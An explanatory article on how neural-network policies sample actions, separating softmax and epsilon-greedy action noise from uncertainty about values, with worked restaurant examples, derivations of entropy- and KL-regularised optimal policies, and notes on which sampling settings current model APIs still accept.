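# Stochastic policies in neural networks: noise in action selection and uncertainty about values

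## Random actions and uncertain values: the basic distinction

In machine learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program, a language model or, in some experiments, a person. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which usually outputs a probability for each available action. A separate step then draws one action at random according to those probabilities. A policy that gives more than one action a non-zero probability is called stochastic, and it allows the same network to act differently in the same situation. Language models usually generate text this way, with the text so far as the situation and the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as the actions. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different text.

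An agent can be certain what each action is worth and still pick at random, or be very unsure and pick the same action every time. Variation in its choices is therefore not a reliable sign of doubt, though people often read it that way. For example, a model that recommends one restaurant seven times out of ten and another three times is not necessarily about 70% confident in the first.

### Policies, rewards and values

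*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020), a brain-imaging study of how people choose between familiar and unfamiliar options, uses the everyday example of choosing where to eat. Suppose, similarly, that someone eats out every Friday at one of two places, A or B. "Always A" and "A when alone, B with friends" are both deterministic policies, because the situation determines the action. "Roll a die and go to B on a six" is a stochastic policy.

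A reward function scores outcomes or actions, and so defines what the agent is to achieve. For the diner it might be the pleasure of the meal minus some allowance for the price. The action value, written Q, is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. "Total" matters here, since a heavy dinner can spoil the next morning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes it in the standard form:

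Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken now, r₀ is the immediate reward, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. E stands for the average over all random outcomes and over the agent's later actions, so an action value is always defined relative to some policy for the later steps.

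Under the epsilon-greedy rule, an agent usually takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimated value. With a small probability ε, it instead picks at random from all the actions. In Murphy's table of two-action cases with ε set to 0.1, the lower-rated action has a 5% probability whether the estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. That probability does not depend on how far apart the estimates are or how much evidence supports them. This is pure action noise, meaning randomness in which action the agent takes when its value estimates are fixed.

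### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the agent does not know. More evidence could reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a diner cares only whether a meal at restaurant B is good, and each meal there is good with the same fixed probability. The diner starts out treating every value of that probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then eats six good meals and two bad ones. The standard updating rule, which Murphy sets out for such problems, uses those counts to compute a posterior, the probabilities an agent assigns to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account. The posterior has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14. After 600 good meals and 200 bad ones, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.015. The diner now has little uncertainty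 left about the probability of a good meal, but the next meal still has about a one in four chance of being bad.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, explains that someone who knew the exact probabilities of the possible outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible. An agent can likewise spread probability over several actions even when it has nothing left to learn.

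Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on how the system is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is normally treated as chance. An observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than by guessing, so under that description the uncertainty was ignorance. Similarly, a program that "draws at random" normally uses a pseudo-random generator, and anyone who knows the generator's starting number can work out the draw in advance. An observer's uncertainty about what an agent will do therefore differs from the agent's uncertainty about what it should do, and can be large even when the agent has none.

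The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also less settled than the textbook distinction suggests. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the definitions in use, considers an agent whose evidence has eliminated all but two hypotheses. Its epistemic uncertainty can be very high if that means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but it is close to zero if measured by how many remain, as some authors do. The disagreement measure seems more useful for questions about action, because an agent left with two hypotheses that rank A and B in opposite orders still does not know where to eat. Here, an agent is "unsure of its values" when the hypotheses it still takes seriously give its actions different values.

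The same distinction appears throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the distribution of returns from the distribution of values. A return is the reward from one run, and it varies by chance. A value is the average return over such runs. It is a single number for any given world, so a distribution over values can only express uncertainty about which world the agent is in, and it narrows as data come in. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks*, point out that returns can vary even in a world without chance, because the agent chooses randomly at later steps. Spread in an agent's returns may therefore come entirely from its own random choices, rather than from chance in the world or gaps in its knowledge.

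### Two ways to be unsure of a value

An action value depends on what the action will lead to and how good that would be. An agent can therefore be uncertain about the value because it is uncertain how the world works or which reward function is right. Epistemic uncertainty about the reward function is called reward uncertainty, while value uncertainty means uncertainty about the action value from either source.

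Suppose the diner is now considering booking a table at B for a guest. In one version, the diner knows that a quiet evening is worth 1 to the guest and a noisy one is worth 0. But B is new, and the chance of a quiet evening there is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The value of booking B is therefore either 0.2 or 0.8, with an average of 0.5. In another version, the diner knows that B is always quiet but has never met the guest, who is equally likely to find a quiet room delightful (worth 0.8) or dull (worth 0.2). The average is again 0.5. Someone who saw only the diner's beliefs about the value of booking B could not tell the two versions apart.

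But they call for different evidence. An evening at B helps with the first question but not the second, which the diner could settle by asking the guest. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general result of this sort. In the construction, a fair coin toss fixes a hidden fact. All the training examples come from a region where the labels are themselves coin flips, unrelated to the hidden fact. The task is to predict the label in another region, where it equals the hidden fact. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden fact would have none. Yet a million more examples from the first region leave it at exactly one bit, while a single example from the other region removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data is gathered as well as on the uncertainty itself. "More evidence could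 reduce it" therefore has to mean evidence of the right kind, and for reward uncertainty, the agent may never meet that kind in the ordinary course of acting.

The phrase "unknown reward function" can mislead because it also covers problems in which the agent observes its rewards. In standard slot-machine problems, called bandits, the agent does not know how much each machine pays, but it receives a number after every pull. Murphy describes agents that keep beliefs about these payoffs, and extends the method to beliefs about both the reward function and how situations follow one another. The agent can learn its reward function by acting as long as it keeps receiving these numbers, which the diner with a silent guest does not.

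An agent can also remain uncertain about an action's value after taking it many times. Moerland and colleagues point out that the agent may know the action's immediate effects perfectly and still not know its value, because that value also depends on how good the later situations are, which the agent has not yet learned.

### Four kinds of agent

Whether an agent is sure of its values and whether it acts at random are separate questions, and all four combinations exist.

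| | Deterministic in action | Random in action |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure of its values** | The maximiser: takes the action it knows to be best | The noisy sampler: knows the values, but draws its action from probabilities that favour the better ones |
| **Unsure of its values** | The averager: takes the action whose value is highest on average across its hypotheses | The hypothesis sampler: draws one hypothesis at random and takes the action that is best under it |

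The noisy sampler usually chooses actions using softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. The hypothesis sampler uses a method called Thompson sampling.

*Signal detection models as contextual bandits* contains a problem that illustrates the contrast within the bottom row. A receiver has to accept or reject a signaller. Accepting gains b if the signaller is of the right type and loses c if it is not, so with a probability p of the right type the average payoff is pb − (1 − p)c. Rejecting has a payoff of zero. The receiver does not know p and holds a posterior over it. An averager puts the mean of that posterior into the formula and accepts if the result is positive, so it makes the same choice at every encounter until the posterior changes. A hypothesis sampler with the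 same posterior draws a value of p from it and applies the formula to that value, so its choice can change between encounters even when the posterior does not.

In the top row, "sure" describes how a program acts, whether or not its estimates deserve confidence. The row therefore includes the many programs that store one estimated value per action and nothing about how reliable it is. Such a program acts as a sure agent would, even when its estimates are very unreliable. Moerland and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish an action it has never tried from one it has tried many times and found poor, and *MaxInfoRL* (2024) makes a similar criticism of softmax sampling.

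### Three agents and the number 73%

A small numerical case makes the comparison exact. There are two actions, A and B.

The noisy sampler assigns A a value of 1.0 and B a value of 0.5, with no uncertainty about either. It chooses by softmax at temperature 0.5, which divides each value by 0.5 and exponentiates the result. This gives A a weight of e², about 7.39, and B a weight of e¹, about 2.72, so the sampler chooses A about 73% of the time.

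The hypothesis sampler is uncertain about the values of A and B. It represents them as independent normal distributions (bell curves) with means of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.574. At each choice, it draws one value for each action and takes the action with the higher draw. The difference between the draws, A minus B, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(0.574² + 0.574²), or about 0.81. It is positive 73% of the time, so the sampler chooses A at that rate. Tomov and colleagues use the same calculation for Thompson sampling with two options, dividing the difference in means by the combined uncertainty. The standard deviation of 0.574 was chosen only to make the two agents choose A equally often.

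The averager holds exactly the hypothesis sampler's beliefs. It compares the means, 1.0 against 0.5, and picks A every time.

| Agent | Probability it gives to A being better | How often it picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sampler | 100% | 73% |
| Hypothesis sampler | 73% | 73% |
| Averager | 73% | 100% |

Only the hypothesis sampler makes the choice with a frequency that matches its confidence. Someone who inferred confidence from behaviour would underestimate the noisy sampler's confidence and mistake the averager for a maximiser with no uncertainty.

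The two random agents differ in where randomness enters. The noisy sampler's values are already fixed when it randomly selects an action, so when it picks B, it takes an action that it rates 0.5 lower than the alternative. The hypothesis sampler first draws a hypothesis about the values at random, then always takes the best action under that hypothesis, so it picks B only when the hypothesis makes B the better action. The averager makes no random draw, although it is as uncertain about the values as the hypothesis sampler.

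The two samplers also differ in what determines the amount of randomness. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, which fits models of both kinds to human choices, treats the amount as a fixed temperature under softmax and as something that scales with total uncertainty under Thompson sampling. The noisy sampler's 0.5 is a setting that could stay the same even if the agent knew everything about A and B, whereas the hypothesis sampler's 0.574 reflects how much that agent still has to learn.

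## Softmax sampling: how scores become random actions

The noisy sampler that chose A 73% of the time used softmax, the formula by which most neural-network policies turn scores into probabilities. For each available action, the network computes a raw score z, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax then gives action i the probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

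where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the actions. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the diner can now choose between three restaurants, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so A has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same scores:

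| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring action takes all the probability. As it rises, the three probabilities approach one third each.

The ratio between two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, one extra point makes an action about 2.7 times as likely, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a temperature means little without the units of the scores. A diner who switched from measuring value in pounds to pence would have to multiply the temperature by 100 to keep choosing with the same probabilities.

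If the scores are action values, the cost of sampling is easy to work out. At temperature 1 the diner gets 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575 on average, against 2 for always going to A, a loss of 0.425 per meal. At temperature 0.5 the loss is 0.149. The diner knows all three values exactly, so the whole loss comes from action noise. (The scores of a fine-tuned language model are generally not values, and the same sum would not measure a loss there.)

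The last step is to draw an action at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes the usual method. The program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the action whose stretch of the line contains it. In the diner's case, 0.70 selects B, whose stretch runs from 0.665 to 0.910. The network's own computation involves no chance, so under controlled conditions the same input gives the same logits. The tutorial includes a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model, and starts both random generators from the same number. On an ordinary processor with matching software, the two copies should produce identical text, even though both are sampling.

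### Epsilon-greedy choice and truncation

With ε at 0.1 and three actions, the epsilon-greedy rule gives A a probability of 0.933, and B and C 0.033 each, whatever the gaps between their scores. The average loss is 0.1, less than under either softmax setting above. But suppose C's value falls to −10 because the kitchen has a hygiene problem. The softmax at temperature 1 now picks C about 4.5 times in a million, and its average loss is 0.269. The epsilon-greedy diner still goes to C once every 30 visits on average, and that diner's average loss rises to 0.433.

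The rules also differ when two actions are nearly tied. If B's score is 1.99 and C's is back at 0, the softmax picks A and B almost equally often, while epsilon-greedy still picks A 93% of the time.

The softmax's sensitivity to gaps can prevent value estimates from converging when an agent learns from its own choices. Asadi and Littman (2017) demonstrated this in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem with two states and two actions. They used SARSA, a standard algorithm that moves each value estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the action the agent takes next. With softmax choice at a temperature of about 0.06, the estimates never settled. Changing the estimates also changes the probabilities of the next actions, so the average value of the next choice can change by more than the estimates did. Two different sets of estimates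 were each consistent with the choices they led to, and the algorithm alternated between them. SARSA with epsilon-greedy choice does converge in small problems of this kind. Asadi and Littman's remedy amounts to a softmax policy whose temperature is recalculated in every state.

The softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. That hardly matters with three restaurants, but a language model chooses from tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each had a one-in-a-million chance, the sampler would pick one of them at 5% of steps. Two forms of truncation deal with this by removing the least likely tokens before sampling.

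Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable actions, gives the rest zero probability and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, the diner at temperature 1 chooses A with probability 0.731 and B with 0.269. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the shortest list of top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 at temperature 1, it keeps A (0.665) and B, which together reach 0.910, and drops C. With p = 0.8 at temperature 0.5, it keeps only A, which has probability 0.867, so the policy becomes deterministic. Unlike top-k, which always keeps the same number of actions, top-p keeps few when the probability is concentrated and many when it is spread out.

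### The Gumbel-max trick

A program can also sample from a softmax without computing the probabilities. It adds a random number to each score and picks the action with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the program picks each action with exactly its softmax probability.

1. For each action, draw a number U evenly from between 0 and 1.
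2. Turn it into Gumbel noise with g = −ln(−ln U).
3. Add the noise to the action's score divided by the temperature.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the draws for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise is then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding it to the scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives totals of 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the diner goes to B.

The proof treats the choice as a race between random events. The quantity E = −ln U follows the exponential distribution, the standard model for the waiting time until a random event such as a radioactive decay. An action's total is z/T − ln E, which equals ln(exp(z/T)/E), so the action with the highest total is the one with the smallest E/exp(z/T). This ratio is also an exponential waiting time, with rate exp(z/T). When several such waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is shortest is its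 rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For action i, this is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), the softmax formula. In the diner example, A, B and C have rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A comes first 66.5% of the time.

Multiplying every total by T does not change which is highest, so the program can instead leave the scores unchanged and add noise of T × g to each. This noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 times the temperature, so temperature measures how much noise the program adds to the scores before comparing them.

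The same choice probabilities can therefore describe either an agent that draws an action at random based on fixed scores or one that always takes the highest of several fluctuating scores. Economists who study consumer choice use the second description in random utility models, where each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the person takes the option with the highest total. They call the softmax formula the multinomial logit model.

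The second description resembles the hypothesis sampler, which also draws values at random and then takes the action with the highest value. But the size of the Gumbel noise depends only on the temperature, so it does not shrink as evidence comes in.

### Why networks are built to sample

Language models output probabilities because of how developers first train them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual first stage, pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the network to give as much probability as possible to each next token in a large body of text. The network has to spread its probability over several tokens because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. A model can always pick the most probable token, but Hydari and Iqbal note that the resulting text can become repetitive.

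Reinforcement learning gives a further reason. Many systems learn by a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the network directly so that actions which turned out well become more probable. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the direction of the adjustment, in its usual compact form, as the average over sampled actions of

∇ log π(a|s) × Â

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ is the slope with respect to the network's parameters, and Â, the advantage, estimates how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that situation.

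For a softmax at temperature 1, the slope with respect to the logit of the action taken is 1 minus that action's probability. For each other action, the slope is the negative of its probability. Suppose the diner samples B and the meal turns out one point better than average. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises B's logit by 0.0755 and lowers A's by 0.0665 and C's by 0.009. B's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.271.

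This would not work with a greedy policy, because a slight change in the logits usually leaves the top action the same. The reward then doesn't change, so there is no gradient to follow. Value-based methods avoid the problem by learning Q and acting greedily on it, but Yang and colleagues found that researchers had hardly explored these methods for language models.

Training also requires the agent to try different actions. When a language model writes, each new situation is the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness in the process comes from the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. A greedy model that got a mathematics problem wrong would give the same wrong answer at every attempt, and the training algorithm would have nothing better to reinforce. Even with sampling, good answers may be rare. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model has an 80% chance of getting each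 one right, only about 1% of attempts succeed. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied, but the model often still takes the same approach to the problem.

### The softmax as the best policy under an entropy bonus

The softmax is a convenient way to choose actions, but the agent gives up some value by using it. It is also the exact solution to a slightly different problem, in which the agent is rewarded for being unpredictable.

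Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is zero when one action has all the probability, and for three actions it peaks at ln 3, about 1.10, when all are equally likely. Suppose the agent has to choose its probabilities to maximise expected value plus temperature times entropy:

F(π) = Σ π(a)Q(a) + T × H(π)

The probabilities must sum to one, which the standard method of Lagrange multipliers handles by adding the term λ(1 − Σ π(a)). Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

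Q(a) − T ln π(a) − T − λ = 0

and therefore

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) × exp(−1 − λ/T)

The last factor is the same for every action, so it must be the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy is therefore the softmax of the action values at temperature T. No other policy does as well, because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different policies always has more entropy than the average of their entropies.

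The diner's numbers at temperature 1 show the trade-off:

| Policy | Average value | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Softmax | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| All three equally | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

Under this objective, the softmax diner gives up 0.425 in exchange for the extra entropy. The derivation assumes every Q(a) is known, so the temperature sets how much the objective rewards randomness and doesn't measure how well the agent knows its values.

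Asadi and Littman derive the same softmax formula differently. They fix the average value that the policy must achieve, then find the policy with the most entropy among those that achieve it. The required average determines the temperature.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning applies the idea to whole sequences of actions by adding an entropy term at every step. This changes what a situation is worth. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a situation under the best policy is the value of its best action. Levine replaces that maximum with a soft maximum, which with an explicit temperature is

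V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T)

Suppose one situation offers a single action worth 2, and another offers three actions worth 1.5 each. An ordinary agent prefers the first. A maximum-entropy agent at temperature 1 prefers the second, because its soft value is 1.5 + ln 3, or about 2.6. Below a temperature of about 0.46, it prefers the first again. The maximum-entropy agent therefore steers towards situations where it will have several good options, rather than just adding noise to an ordinary plan.

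Levine derives the method from probability theory. He introduces an imaginary signal that marks a step as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of the reward, and asks which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. The resulting posterior over actions is the softmax policy. The calculation starts from a known reward function, so the posterior does not represent the agent's doubt about which action is best, though the word can suggest that. In the diner's case, the posterior puts 0.245 on B even though B is certainly worse than A.

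Taking the derivation's inference too literally causes an error when outcomes depend on luck, because assuming that every step was optimal also assumes good luck. At temperature 1, a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of 0 scores about 5.4, higher than a guaranteed value of 5, although the gamble's average value is 0.1. Levine corrects this by keeping the world's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary.

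In language model training, the entropy term is usually a small bonus meant to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early. Yang and colleagues report that too small a bonus fails to prevent this and too large a bonus makes the output too random. They also cite work that found higher entropy at tokens where the model plans or changes direction than at tokens where it carries out a step, so giving every token the same bonus is inefficient. It is unclear how much the bonus matters, since researchers have obtained strong results both with and without it.

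### Sampling noise over a long task

A small chance of choosing a non-greedy action adds up over many steps. If the chance is 1% at each step and independent between steps, the agent makes the greedy choice 100 times in a row in about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) and departs from it at least once in the other 63%. Reducing that 63% to 5% would require a chance of about one in 2,000 per step.

Temperature strongly affects how often sampling picks a lower-scoring action. Suppose there are two actions at each step, and their logits always differ by 4.6. At temperature 1, the chance of picking the lower-scoring action is 1% per step, and the chance of picking it at least once in 100 steps is 63%. At temperature 0.5, those chances fall to about one in 10,000 and 1%.

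Real departures are spread unevenly. If 95 of the 100 steps are certain and the other five each have a 20% chance of departure, the average chance is still 1% per step, and the chance of at least one departure is 67%, much as before. But every departure now happens at one of those five steps, where the choice may well matter more.

Each sampled token also affects later ones, because a language model appends it to the text and computes the next probabilities from the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal describe a second loop in agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and act on the results. The program reads the generated text as an action, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. Their example is a customer-support agent with invented logits for four possible actions. At temperature 1, the model gives 64% to looking up the customer's order, 20% to escalating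 the case, 14% to asking for clarification and 2% to denying the request. Out of a thousand customers with the same complaint, about 19 would be refused, even though refusal is the least likely action. At temperature 2, about 79 would be. In practice, a tool's name usually consists of several tokens, and runs that choose different tools diverge at the first token that differs.

Most sampled differences matter far less. A reply may begin with "Sure" in one run and "Of course" in another, and the customer gets the same refund. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish this variation in wording from variation in actions. The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the action changes. In their example, a database query selects active accounts in one run and active or pending accounts in another. The queries are almost identical as text but return different records. A paragraph of explanation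 can change completely without affecting what the agent does.

The 63% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent acts differently. If one departure in 50 changed an action, the chance of a changed action over the same 100 steps would be about 2%. The gap in action value separately measures how much worse a changed action is. An unnecessary order lookup wastes a few seconds and the agent can carry on, while a wrongly denied refund may be hard to undo. For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording each action and tool result as well as the final answer, and checking consequential actions before the program carries them out.

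Models that write out their reasoning before answering sample many more tokens. Over 5,000 tokens, even a 0.1% chance of a departure at each token makes at least one almost certain (99.3%), and two runs may then reason quite differently. Ordinary sampling over a long chain of tokens can produce this variety, and a standard network does not branch at random internally. Hydari and Iqbal caution against concluding from the variety that the network considered several lines of argument and picked one at random.

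### Which settings callers can still change

Callers used to be able to reduce this noise simply by lowering the temperature, but several providers no longer allow this on their newer models. Anthropic states that its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 was less restrictive and accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts all three, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention that text generated with non-default settings on that model might lack a watermark.

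OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that for Claude Sonnet 5 the three settings "are no longer supported and will be ignored". A caller who asks for temperature 0 there may therefore believe that sampling is off when the request has had no effect. The main control in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* is "effort", which governs how long the model thinks, along with speed and cost. Effort is not a sampling setting, and a model that thinks for longer samples more tokens.

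OpenAI has imposed similar limits. According to an error message that a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, GPT-5 mini supports only the default temperature of 1. With GPT-5.4, callers can set temperature and top-p, and see the log-probabilities of tokens, only when they turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a proposed code change on GitHub. Fixing the random seed does not fully replace these controls. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and does not guarantee identical results.

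When reasoning is on, someone testing such a model can't turn the noise down or read the probabilities directly, so they have to estimate them by repeating the same request. This takes many runs when the action is rare. An action with a 2% chance, like the refusal in the customer-support example, has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

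## Why the most probable action need not be the highest-valued one

A policy with sampling switched off always takes its most probable action, which may be a poor one. Whether the most probable action also has the highest value depends on how the network learned its probabilities and on what "value" means.

Suppose the diner estimates a meal at A to be worth 2 and one at B to be worth 1. The diner chooses by softmax at temperature 1, and so goes to A on 73% of Fridays. But B hired a better chef last month, and a meal there is now worth 3. B is therefore the best action under the true reward function, while A is still the best under the diner's outdated estimates. A friend who knows nothing about the food or the estimates could infer values from the policy itself, reasoning that someone who goes to A so often must like it more. A is also the best action under these inferred values.

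Values computed from the probabilities in this way always agree with them. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for language models. Any logits a model produces are the optimal action values for some reward function, if value includes an entropy bonus. This holds for badly trained models too, so it is not evidence that the most probable token is a good choice by any standard other than that reward function.

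### Preferences and value estimates

A network trained by policy gradient doesn't need to estimate the value of its actions. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls the logits of such a network "action preferences" to distinguish them from action values. Unlike a value estimate, a preference has no correct figure to approach as data come in. *Policy-gradient methods*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces an earlier draft of the textbook, states that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward".

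Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1.0 and action B always gives 0.9. A softmax over those values at temperature 1 picks A 52.5% of the time, however long the agent keeps learning. A policy gradient with a step size of 0.1 instead widens the gap between the two logits by an average of 2 × 0.1 × p(1 − p) × 0.1 per update, where p is the current probability of A and the last 0.1 is the difference in value. Starting from equal logits, the gap reaches 4.6 after about 5,400 updates, which gives A a probability of 99%. After 54,000 updates the gap is about 7.0 and still growing. If the values differed by 1 instead of 0.1, the gap would reach 4.6 after about 540 updates. The gap therefore depends on how long training has lasted as well as on how much better A is.

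The more probable action can also be the worse one. If the two restaurants swap values after those first 5,400 updates, the same rule needs another 5,400 to make the probabilities equal again, and until then the policy favours the worse restaurant. Progress is slow at first because the policy hardly ever chooses B. An agent that kept value estimates, and moved each one a tenth of the way towards every new result, would rank the restaurants correctly after seven visits to each.

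Many policy-gradient systems train a value estimate alongside the policy and use it to determine whether an outcome was better than expected. The policy can select actions without this estimate.

Soft Q-learning, by contrast, trains the network to estimate action values for the problem with an entropy bonus. The policy is a softmax whose logits are those values divided by the temperature, so the most probable action is always the one with the highest estimate. That estimate may be wrong, and even a correct one includes the bonus for acting randomly later. This bonus is why the maximum-entropy agent described earlier preferred three actions worth 1.5 each to a single action worth 2.

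### Likely text in a pretrained model

Before any fine-tuning, a language model's probabilities track how often text occurs, regardless of whether it is accurate or carefully written. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. It is useful for a model to know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes, but the code its users want may be rare in the training data.

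The most probable output can also be wrong because the correct answer's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 60% of the time, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. The most probable text is the wrong answer, at 40% against 6% for each correct phrasing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that a model's most likely output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution can improve on it substantially. One such method samples several chains of reasoning and takes the answer that most of them reach.

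It is misleading to say that a pretrained model "rates" a likely continuation highly, because its training objective scored continuations only by whether they matched the training text.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fine-tuning adds a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each whole answer counts as a single action here.

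Developers usually also charge the model for straying from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and without the charge the language model may end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time. The charge is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

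D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy hardly ever gave. The developer wants the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) − β × D(π‖π_ref)

The solution takes four steps.

1. Combine the two terms into one sum: J = −β Σ π(a) {ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − r(a)/β}.
2. Write r(a)/β as ln exp(r(a)/β) and move it inside the logarithm: J = −β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β))].
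3. The quantities π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) do not usually sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper set of probabilities, π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z.
4. Substitute π* into the expression: J = −β × D(π‖π*) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and it gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, π* is the softmax of the rewards at temperature β.

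Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first 90% and the second 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments, and over that range the best policy changes completely:

| β | Answer with reward 0 | Answer with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.455 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |
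| 0.05 | about 2 in 100 million | almost 100% |

At β = 1, a policy that always gave the better answer would receive a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, for a total of −1.30. The unchanged reference policy would get a reward of 0.1 and no penalty. The best policy gets a reward of 0.232 and a penalty of 0.073, for a total of 0.159. It gives the worse answer 77% of the time even though the reward function is known exactly.

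The order flips when the difference in reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the reference probabilities. Here the ratio is 9 and the reward difference is 1, so the order flips at β = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. Long answers can have reference probabilities that differ by far more than a factor of nine, and a better answer then needs a larger reward advantage to become the more probable one.

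Lowering the sampling temperature does not change which answer is most probable. The logit of each answer is its reward divided by β plus the logarithm of its reference probability, and the temperature divides both terms equally. At β = 1 and temperature zero, the fine-tuned model always gives the worse answer, and its average reward falls from 0.232 to 0.

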